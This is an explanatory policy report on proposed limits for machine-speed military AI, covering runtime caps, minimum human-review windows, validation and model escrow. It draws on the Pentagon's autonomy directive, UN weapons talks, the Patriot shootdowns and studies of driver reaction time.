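# Limits on machine-speed military AI: time caps, model validation and air-gapped escrow

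## What military AI does at machine speed, and what could slow it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for threats, rank possible targets, steer weapons and, in some weapons, choose a target and attack it. These systems can propose or carry out actions faster than people can review them. Researchers, advocacy groups and legislators have responded by proposing caps on how long a system may act unsupervised, minimum times for human review, automatic halts, testing models before use, and depositing sealed copies of the models that pass in offline storage. The effect of any of these measures would depend on which steps the software performs and at which points a person is still involved.

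### The decision cycle

Military writers often describe combat as a four-step cycle, an idea introduced by the US colonel John Boyd. A force observes by collecting information through its sensors and scouts. It orients by working out what the information means, such as whose vehicles it has detected and where they are heading. It decides between courses of action, and it acts. It then observes the result, and the cycle starts again. Tempo is how fast a force completes this cycle compared with its opponent. The core of the military case for speed is that the side with the higher tempo can act on a situation while the other side is still trying to understand it.

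Software now does part of the work at every step. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a platform from the US company Palantir that merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media. Image-recognition models track vehicles and structures in the merged data, and the platform alerts an operator when a condition the operator has set is met. That covers observing and much of orienting. At the deciding step, other programs generate courses of action and rank them. Militaries have had such programs since the 1970s, but the early ones used hand-written decision trees, while current ones learn patterns from data. At the acting step, Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that finish a drone's attack after jamming has cut the radio link. In a test, Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E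 fighter in simulated combat against a second, piloted Gripen, with a human on board to supervise.

*Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes autonomous weapons as a way to cut the time between detecting a target and firing on it from minutes to seconds. Human review then takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose that detection, identification and the choice of a weapon take ten minutes by hand, and an officer then spends one minute reviewing the result. Review is about 9 percent of the total. If software does the earlier steps in ten seconds, the same minute is about 86 percent. Review latency, the delay that human review adds between a machine's proposal and the action, has not changed, but it is now nearly all that remains to cut. Wood and colleagues expect pressure to shorten review especially in air combat, where commanders may come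 to view the human as a "temporal bottleneck".

### Three kinds of system

"Military AI" covers systems with little in common, and a limit that suits one can be useless or dangerous in another. The most important differences here are who picks the target and how much time the situation allows.

Defensive weapons that fire on incoming missiles and shells leave the least time for a delay. The US already fields one example, the C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) guns, which shoot down projectiles on their way to a base. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper from the US advocacy group ARI, lists C-RAM among the weapons that any compulsory delay should exempt, because the flight of the shell fixes the time available. ARI adds that some air defences already give a supervisor a short period to step in, so a delay would not be entirely new to US practice. The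 main US rule in this field, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts weapons that defend occupied bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and that they fire on equipment and not on people.

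Loitering munitions are drones that circle over an area until they find a target, then crash into it. Russia deployed one called the V2U in February 2025. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, its sensors and software let it operate where jamming blocks radio control, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. That makes it an autonomous weapon system, meaning one that can select and engage targets without further human input once activated. A C-RAM gun in automatic mode also fits the definition. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar transmitters, has had this capability since around 1990, but its behaviour is easy to predict because it responds to one simple kind of signal. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard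 AI Research and its Applications*, argue that weapons with learned models fail in less obvious ways, such as when a targeting model trained on forest scenes misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or plans and leaves the action to people. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli database of individuals. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender uses phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address to give each person a risk score, then flags the people with the highest scores for possible lethal action. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator approves every strike, and has likened the software to a glorified Excel sheet.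 Commercial language models have also been used for decision support in war, including in the 2026 Iran campaign, but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found no public evidence that the Pentagon uses any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

The law follows these distinctions only partly. The U.S. Department of Defense directive covers only weapon systems and excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so software that only ranks targets seems to fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects to this boundary. It argues that the software chain that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system and should be regulated as one. This matters in practice because a limit that applies only to "weapons" would miss a program that fills a strike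 list faster than anyone can read it.

### In the loop, on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each action before the machine takes it, while a human on the loop can stop a machine that otherwise acts on its own. According to Just Security, the first arrangement corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The second is closest to the Pentagon's "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons.

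Neither label is a fixed property of a weapon. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can run a whole mission by themselves, as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on every attack, which would put the human in the loop. Accounts of the Turkish Kargu-2 also differ. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human carries out its strikes, but some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that it had attacked in Libya with no data link to an operator. STM disputes that reading. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and machine-executed modes according to the mission. Outside observers who know only which drone a country owns therefore know little about whether a human authorises its attacks.

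US policy does not require a human in the loop either. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often mistakenly cite such a requirement. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left this phrase vague because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting.

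A person can have the formal power to stop a weapon but too little time to use it. As an illustration, suppose a ship's radar detects a missile six kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 20 seconds. If the ship's gun has to open fire before the missile comes within 1.5 kilometres, a person or a machine must decide within 15 seconds of detection whether to fire. If the radar and its software take five of those seconds to establish a track and classify it, the operator has ten left. If eight missiles arrive together, that leaves a little over one second for each. Requiring the operator to approve each shot would not add time, so the operator would have to approve eight shots almost unseen or lose the ship.

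Time also helps an operator only if they can tell that something is wrong. In one scenario from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, a system selects a lethal target using faulty sensors, and the operator cannot override it in time. The screen may show nothing unusual until late, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes a late objection even less likely. Jamming can also cut the operator's link to the system, which removes their veto altogether.

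Approval can come too early as well as too late. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. A commander approved the target, but under the present definitions it is unclear whether that approval covers the tanks the swarm now hunts down one by one.

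Official definitions refer to timing but give no figure. The directive requires that operators be able to intervene in an operator-supervised weapon's use "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A glossary by US experts in an unofficial US–China dialogue, published by the Brookings Institution (2024), divides "meaningful human control" into informed and conscious decisions, sufficient information, and a tested weapon used by trained people. It sets no minimum number of seconds, though an informed and conscious decision is hard to imagine without one.

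### The proposed limits

The proposals address six separate problems. A runtime cap limits how long a system may act, or how many actions it may take, before a person must review and renew its permission. A decision window gives people time to judge a machine's recommendation to use force by setting a minimum delay before the action; ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes five seconds, with waivers for commanders. A circuit breaker stops an exchange from escalating by halting or restricting automated activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law borrows the device from stock markets to protect against what some call a flash war, in which opposing automated systems react to each other before people can intervene. Validation tests whether a system does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it. Escrow would place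 a copy of the approved model with a custodian, on a computer with no network connection, so that inspectors can compare the fielded version with it. The sixth problem is whether a rival can check the other limits, because each one reassures a rival only as far as the rival has grounds to believe in it.

These ideas come from different authors with different purposes, and no known government policy or treaty adopts them all together. Testing is the furthest advanced. A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires realistic tests before use and further tests after software changes, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the required senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. The directive also contains the closest thing to a runtime cap. A weapon must finish its engagement within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, or else break off or seek the operator's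 input. The directive sets no figure for the time or the area. Because it binds US forces, Simmons-Edler and colleagues go too far in writing that no binding standards govern how military AI is designed, validated or deployed, but their claim is fair as a description of relations between states.

The five-second window, the military circuit breaker and model escrow remain proposals. Several bills from 2026 approach the same problems by other routes:

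- A House bill, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported, would require human oversight of intentionally lethal AI use. For five years commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. Missile defence is exempt.
- A Senate bill, in the summary of Senator Coons's office's *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), would require that operators can monitor any deployed AI system and switch it off by hand, while also directing the Pentagon to make the fullest practicable use of AI.
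- The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Schiff introduced in June, concerns design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.
- A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

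The Belfer Center found no global agreement on military AI, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks. It counted 129 countries in favour of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, 12 against and 54 yet to take a position. The opponents include the United States, Russia, India and the United Kingdom, so a treaty written by the majority alone would leave out some of the militaries it most needs to cover. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) reports that 60 countries have endorsed a US-led political declaration on responsible military use of AI.

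On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the US directive and ordered a review every year after that. The 90 days ran out in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* (2026) noted at the time. No public report of a new directive has followed, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The memorandum also has terms on disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems, according to the law firm summary in Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Those terms are relevant to whether a fielded model is still the one that was tested.

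## Caps on how long a system may act unsupervised

A runtime cap ends a system's permission to act unless a person renews it. This requires less human involvement than keeping a human in the loop, but it is stricter than having a human on the loop. If the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off, a system with a human on the loop keeps running, while a capped system stops when its permission expires. Treaties have set limits of this kind, in hours and days, for mines but not for weapons that use AI.

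### How a cap would work

Suppose a commander sends loitering munitions to look for enemy artillery in a valley and allows them to attack without asking. If the time cap runs from launch, a long flight may use up most of the allowed time. If it runs from when the munitions switch to attack mode, the permission may rest on old information, as in Just Security's example of a brigade whose drones arrive after the tanks have scattered. The safest starting point is the last moment a person saw current information about the area, because the cap is meant to limit how much the situation can change after that.

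Elapsed time is the easiest limit to measure, but it does not limit the number of attacks, because a system may act ten times as often in a heavy battle as in a quiet hour. A cap on actions does, but the system may reach it within minutes, when the fighting is heaviest. A cap on area keeps the system among the people and buildings that the commander considered. A drone with a single warhead can strike only once, but a decision-support system fires no munitions and can recommend targets for as long as it has power. A workable rule would probably combine several caps and stop the system at whichever it reaches first.

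When its time cap expires, a mine can blow itself up or deactivate. A drone in the air needs somewhere to go, and a gun that protects a base from shells may do more harm by stopping than by continuing to fire. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a weapon that loses its permission to attack should keep its permissions to navigate, follow a target, relay data or fly back to a set area. Oktenli is writing about weapons whose sensors or radio links fail, but the same fallback would suit an expired cap. The rule also has to cover attacks already under way. The simplest version bars new attacks but lets a missile that can no longer be recalled finish its flight.

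There is no effective cap if software can extend its own permission or if an unanswered request counts as approval. The cap also becomes a formality if an officer renews permission without checking what the system has done or whether conditions have changed. The person who renews should have the authority to order the attack and should see more evidence than the system's own report that all is well. That evidence should include a list of what the system has attacked since the last renewal, with some of those attacks checked against another source. It should also show whether the sensors and navigation still work, whether civilians have moved into the area and whether the software is still the approved version.

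### Expected errors before review

The number of errors a system can be expected to make before anyone looks depends on three quantities:

*expected errors before review = action rate × error probability × cap length*

If a system carries out 60 actions an hour and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an 8-hour cap allows 480 actions before review, with an expected 4.8 errors. A 30-minute cap allows 30 actions, with an expected 0.3 errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one before review is about 99 percent under the 8-hour cap and 26 percent under the 30-minute cap.

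A shorter cap does not by itself make the system more accurate. Sixteen half-hour periods with 0.3 expected errors each add up to 4.8, the same as one eight-hour period. A shorter cap helps only if a reviewer finds and corrects a problem, and isolated random errors often leave little to correct.

The formula's average is misleading when one fault affects every action. A targeting model trained on the wrong terrain may misread every vehicle, so all of its actions may be wrong, whether it takes 30 or 480. A 1 percent chance of a fault that spoils all 480 actions also gives 4.8 expected errors, but the actual number is either 0 or 480.

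This is also the case in which a cap helps most. If the first half-hourly review always catches the fault, the system takes 30 wrong actions. If each review has only an even chance of catching it, the average rises to about 60. If the chance is one in ten, an average of about 244 of the 480 actions go wrong before someone notices or the eight hours end. A short cap with careless reviews can therefore allow more wrong actions than a cap several times as long with careful ones.

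Forces rarely field a single unit, and units that run the same model share its faults. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) call reliance on one "best" model a predictable single point of failure. They add that adapting a public model to a new task changes only a small part of its network, so weaknesses in the original probably survive. Two weapons from different manufacturers could fail the same way if both companies started from the same model. The table extends the example to 100 units.

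| | 8-hour cap | 30-minute cap |
|---|---|---|
| Actions before review, one unit | 480 | 30 |
| Expected errors, one unit, independent faults | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Wrong actions, one unit, if a fault affects all of them | 480 | 30 |
| Wrong actions, 100 units with the same fault | 48,000 | 3,000 |
| Renewals needed per hour, 100 units | 12.5 | 200 |

Few forces could carry out 48,000 attacks in eight hours, but software that recommends targets could list that many. One remedy is to suspend every unit that runs the same model as soon as an officer refuses to renew one unit's permission to act unsupervised, although this works only for units still in radio contact.

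The last row of the table shows how much staff time a short cap requires. If each renewal takes two minutes, 200 renewals an hour take 400 minutes of work, enough to occupy nearly seven officers full-time. A force that will not assign that many officers will end up with either longer caps or renewals that nobody really reviews.

### Mines with a built-in expiry

The 1907 Hague Convention VIII addressed a simpler form of this problem. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them no longer controls them. A drifting mine explodes against any ship it hits, military or civilian, and nobody can call it back, so the convention limits how long it stays dangerous. For anchored mines and torpedoes, the convention uses an event instead of a time limit. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and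 a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

The one-hour limit is the same for every navy and every mission, but the convention sets no acceptable failure rate for the mechanism. It also covers only mines that explode on contact, so later types that react to a ship's magnetism or sound fall outside its wording. A cap written for today's drones could become outdated in the same way.

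Amended Protocol II of 1996, which restricts land mines, is more exact. It requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows at most 10 percent to fail. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it, for example when its battery runs out, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the full 10 percent fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to work in 99 of every 100 of those mines.

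A runtime cap can fail too, so a rule modelled on the protocol would state how often it may fail and require a back-up that works on a different principle, such as a fuel supply or battery that runs out soon after the permitted time ends.

The protocol also allows supervision in place of the timer. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand need no self-destruct mechanism if they are inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. The fixed number of days does not apply to anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance. Those must, so far as is feasible, stop working once they no longer serve the military purpose for which they were laid.

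Mines are only partly comparable to AI systems. A mine stays in place or drifts, responds to one kind of trigger, and nobody renews its permission to act, so its designers can settle everything in the factory. With a drone that searches for targets, most of the difficulty is in renewing that permission.

### The Pentagon's time-and-place clause

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else to break off or ask the operator. This requirement is closer to the treatment of anti-vehicle mines than to the 30-day rule. It supplies two parts of a runtime cap, a limit and a consequence when the weapon reaches it.

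However, the clause applies to each engagement separately, so a weapon could seemingly carry out 480 attacks in a row without triggering it, as long as each stayed within its own time and area. The limits are also whatever the commander intended, so an eight-hour permission complies if the commander intended eight hours. The clause guards against a weapon that strays from its orders, but offers much less protection against a fault that repeats while the weapon stays within them.

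The directive requires developers to demonstrate in testing that a system complies with the clause. According to the Modern War Institute article, newer US test procedures already call for trials under electronic attack and in degraded conditions, but they do not explicitly require testers to track a weapon's permission state. This is the set of actions its software may execute at a given moment without new human input. Without a record of it, it would be hard to show that a weapon stopped when it should have.

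The clause may change when the Pentagon publishes its overdue update of the directive.

### The Red Cross and the UN talks

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person can exercise judgement over a specific attack. It did not specify a maximum duration in minutes or hours. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), the ICRC also wants effective supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time.

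The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which Amended Protocol II belongs. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Limits on duration have been under discussion there for some time. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the convention's group of governmental experts agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

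The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft of December 18, 2025, recommended restrictions on the "duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake autonomously, which covers most of what a runtime cap could limit. It also recommended that states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement, and that people can deactivate it in time or it can destroy or deactivate itself. Unlike the draft's outright prohibitions, these measures were worded with "should". The draft gave no figures, so a state could have met the recommendation on duration with a limit of a minute or a month.

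In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on September 1, 2026, at the start of the group's final week, Human Rights Watch urged delegates to keep the paragraph with these limits, by then number 36. On the last day, US and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text in a closed meeting. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the pace of the changes, according to Tan's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on the Washington Post. The deletions included requirements that systems be predictable and reliable and that people review the targets an AI system selects. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reported the deletion of the target-review requirement. Several of the deleted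 provisions resemble ones in the Pentagon's directive.

All 128 member states then accepted the result, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down". Neither press account lists the limits on duration among the deletions or confirms that they survived. The following week, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements still specify how humans are to exercise judgement and control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria told the same meeting that the text had lost important paragraphs.

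Some of the resistance was to constant human control, which is stricter than a cap. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that it did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. A delegation left unnamed in a third United Nations transcript said that control throughout a weapon's operation contradicts the notion of autonomy and would be impossible in practice. A runtime cap avoids that objection because the weapon acts alone between renewals. But a cap does not satisfy Russia, which told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of control.

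The review conference met in Geneva from November 16 to the early hours of November 21. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". States dropped both and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to US and Russian opposition.

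A binding cap on duration is therefore unlikely to come from this forum soon. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere, which would make agreement easier but would probably leave out both countries that weakened the text.

### A fixed number or a fixed procedure

Even governments that favour limits could object that no single time cap suits different missions. A gun that defends a base may fire many times in a minute, while an underwater drone may patrol for weeks and meet nothing. A half-hour cap would be too loose for the gun and pointless for the drone. Wood and colleagues make the related point that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more.

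Oktenli argues in the Modern War Institute article that a requirement should "specify the process, not dictate one number". He applies this to weapons that regain a permission after jamming, but the same reasoning applies to caps. A rule could let the time limit vary but require every commander to set one before the mission, record the reasons for it, name the person who may renew it and state what evidence that person must see.

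Something close to this already happens on US warships with the Aegis combat system, as Feldman and colleagues describe. Before each deployment, when there is time to think, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of automatic and semi-automatic behaviour that the captain can activate.

Devitt generalises the practice in a proposal for "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients decide on their medical treatment before they become unable to choose. Devitt argues that training can speed up rule-of-thumb decisions to some extent but cannot speed up careful deliberation, so the deliberation has to come before the fighting. Commanders would first work with the system in trials, exercises and simulations. The simulation would slow a fast system down so that people could examine each decision, and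 speed a slow one up so that they could follow a voyage of weeks. Commanders would then authorise a set of future actions in an explicit document, which investigators could later compare with what happened.

Devitt leaves the operational limits for others to set, and leaves open whether such systems are predictable enough for the scheme to work. The medical comparison also has a weakness, because a commander signs for an attack on other people, not for their own care. A commander can usually decide again an hour later, whereas a care directive takes effect because the patient can no longer decide. That is a good reason to give every advance control directive an expiry time, which would make it a runtime cap with the reasoning attached.

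The exposure formula is one way to quantify such a procedure. A force would decide how many expected errors it will tolerate before review, then divide that number by the action rate and the error probability. With a tolerance of 0.3 and an error probability of 1 percent, a system that acts six times an hour could run unsupervised for five hours, one that acts 60 times an hour for 30 minutes, and one that acts 600 times an hour for three minutes. The error probability would have to come from tests under realistic conditions, and a force in a hurry has a strong incentive to choose an optimistic figure.

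Good test results also carry a risk. If the measured error rate falls to 0.1 percent, the same tolerance allows 300 actions before review instead of 30, and a shared fault that the tests missed could make all 300 wrong. A sound procedure would therefore need a fixed ceiling on the number of actions, however well the system had tested. The mine protocol suggests that states can agree on fixed numbers for a narrow class of weapon, so ceilings for, say, loitering munitions used near towns look more achievable than one cap for all military AI. Outsiders would also understand such ceilings more easily than a limit that exists only in a commander's intentions.

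An enemy could try to exploit any of these schemes by jamming the radio link so that nobody can renew the permission. Oktenli answers a similar objection to his own proposal by arguing that enemies jam links and sensors anyway, and that a weapon with full authority and poor information "converts uncertainty into permission". He would let a weapon keep attacking some classes of target if several independent sensors on board agree. Some weapons would still break off attacks that they could have completed correctly, and how much this matters militarily depends on the mission. A loitering munition that flies for less time than its cap never needs to renew its permission, so jamming the renewal gains the enemy nothing. A drone that patrols all day would have to stop attacking when its cap ran out and wait for the link to return.

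## Minimum time for human review

A decision window lets an officer review an attack before it happens and prevent it, whereas an officer whose system reaches its runtime cap reviews past attacks and decides whether the system may continue.

Because someone has to consider every action, a decision window is more protective than a time cap, but it also requires more work from reviewers. A system that takes 60 actions an hour needs two renewals an hour under a 30-minute cap, but 60 reviews under a decision window.

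Such a rule must also specify what happens if nobody responds before the window closes. If the attack then goes ahead, the person is on the loop, with a guaranteed few seconds to object. If the attack waits for approval, the person is in the loop, and the window only prevents them from approving too quickly.

### The five-second proposal

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require by law a minimum of five seconds for human review. It wants the law to treat human approval as the norm and fully autonomous attack as an exception that someone has to justify. This suggests that a reviewer's silence would not count as approval, although a five-second delay alone would not guarantee that.

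Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress, as the government already does for some cyber operations and covert action. The rule would not apply to weapons that stop incoming munitions. Besides C-RAM guns, ARI names Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying rockets and missiles within milliseconds. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as vehicles and ships when the situation allows a delay. Five seconds would be a minimum, so commanders could set longer windows where many civilians are present or the type of target is unclear. ARI pairs the delay with a scheme to certify AI systems before the Pentagon buys them.

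ARI bases the number on three other time thresholds. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even a minimal understanding of a situation. In its account, understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less and less, and at about ten seconds waiting starts to have real disadvantages. The first two thresholds come from research on drivers, and the third comes from a simulation in which civilian volunteers played infantry soldiers. Neither the driving research nor the simulation supports the thresholds as well as ARI implies.

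### What the driver studies measured

The main driver study is *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017). In it, 34 people watched animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road seen from a car with four or six others around it. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a map and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

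Participants made fewer mistakes about the number of cars as the clips got longer, up to about seven seconds. Their placement of the cars improved up to about 12 seconds, and their judgement of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. ARI's seven-second mark therefore fits the simplest measure. The speed result is arguably more relevant to weapons, because an operator often has to use an object's movement to work out what it is and where it is going.

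The three-second mark has a weaker basis. Before the main experiment, seven people watched similar clips and pressed a key once they felt ready to take over the car safely. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and the shortest time was three. This shortest time reflects when someone in a small group felt ready, so it does not establish that understanding fails below three seconds.

Other driving research gives ARI better support. Lu and colleagues describe a simulator study in which few drivers got through a hazard safely with two seconds' warning, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. Harder tasks took longer. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds and found that drivers needed at least eight to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all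 along. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) put the figure for visually distracted drivers at about seven seconds.

People also vary in how quickly they respond. Research by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised in Claims Journal (2017), found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. Drivers who had been busy with another task took longer. A system designed for the average driver will therefore give many others too little time, and the same is presumably true of weapons and their operators.

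The general pattern seen in drivers probably holds for weapons operators too. People need seconds, not fractions of a second, to take in a moving scene, and they need longer when the scene is crowded or their attention was elsewhere. The specific numbers transfer poorly, because operators could need more or less time than drivers. An operator who has been following a target for several minutes before the recommendation appears may need less time than a driver who looks up from a game. Operators also train for the task.

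However, a driver looks directly at the road, whereas an operator often sees only symbols that the software has already classified. If the classification is wrong, looking at the symbol for longer may not reveal it. An enemy may also disguise itself, which other road users rarely do. Participants in the 2017 experiment reproduced a traffic layout but made no decisions, and Lu and colleagues caution that their results may understate the time people need. They conclude that no general recommendation is possible because the time depends so strongly on the complexity of the traffic, which makes it hard to derive a single statutory number from their work.

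### Ten seconds of old data

The ten-second mark comes from an experiment on delays in position data, not in human review. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 volunteers guard a simulated checkpoint, where their task was to shoot enemies and spare friendly soldiers. Volunteers could call up a map that showed their own side's soldiers as blue dots. In two of the four rounds, the dots lagged ten seconds behind the soldiers' real positions.

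Volunteers still shot more than 90 percent of the enemies in every round, but they shot at friendly soldiers much more often when the map lagged. The differences between rounds were large, accounting for about 32 percent of the variation in wrongful shots after setting aside individual differences (partial eta squared, calculated from the published test statistic). Telling the volunteers about the lag made no detectable difference.

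This experiment shows the danger of deciding on old information. It sets no upper limit on review time, because nobody in it had ten seconds to think. Bryant and Smith tested only one length of lag, and they describe the choice of ten seconds as somewhat arbitrary. Even a five-second review window would recreate the danger if the display froze while the operator was thinking. If the display keeps updating, a longer window gives the operator newer information as well as more time. The system should also check, just before it fires, that the target is still where the operator saw it.

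### The Patriot and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot, an air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects by computer, had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in self-defence.

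ARI uses this case to show how little time operators get. It says that less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact, and argues that the operator was little more than a witness. But the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, so its figure deserves more weight.

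The crew had a minute available, so a five-second minimum would have changed nothing. It probably would not have applied anyway, because ARI exempts the interception of incoming munitions, and the crew believed they were looking at one. An exemption that depends on the machine's classification fails when that classification is wrong. One remedy would be to exempt only weapons that physically cannot engage anything larger than a shell or a rocket, but Patriot is built to shoot at both aircraft and missiles.

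The inquiry found that a longer wait might well have saved the Tornado. The system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, even if the crew had not thought any harder. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training also focused on recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

Extra time helps reviewers most when they have other information to check the machine against, and the crew also had little of that. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The battery lacked one set of codes for identifying friendly aircraft, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had a fault unknown to its crew. The inquiry thought that a fuller picture would have made the battery more likely to recognise the aircraft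 as friendly.

The Army's response was, in effect, an early decision window. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned them to ready. Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who later led a study of the shootdowns, writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before an attack. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once, and its missile found and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

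The second look failed because the same command ended the delay and authorised the attack. A decision window needs a separate order to fire, which nobody can give by accident while preparing the weapon.

### Do extra seconds improve judgement?

In 2004, the general in charge of US air-defence artillery asked the Army's research laboratory to examine the two Patriot shootdowns. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley concluded that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require. Crews spend long hours with nothing happening and then have to understand a crisis at once, which people do badly.

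An experiment can separate automation bias from bad luck or bad equipment in a way that case histories like these cannot. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with members of the public. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. A decision aid then offered a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers described the aid as either an AI or a human analyst, and varied its confidence and whether it was right. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation and could not revise their answers.

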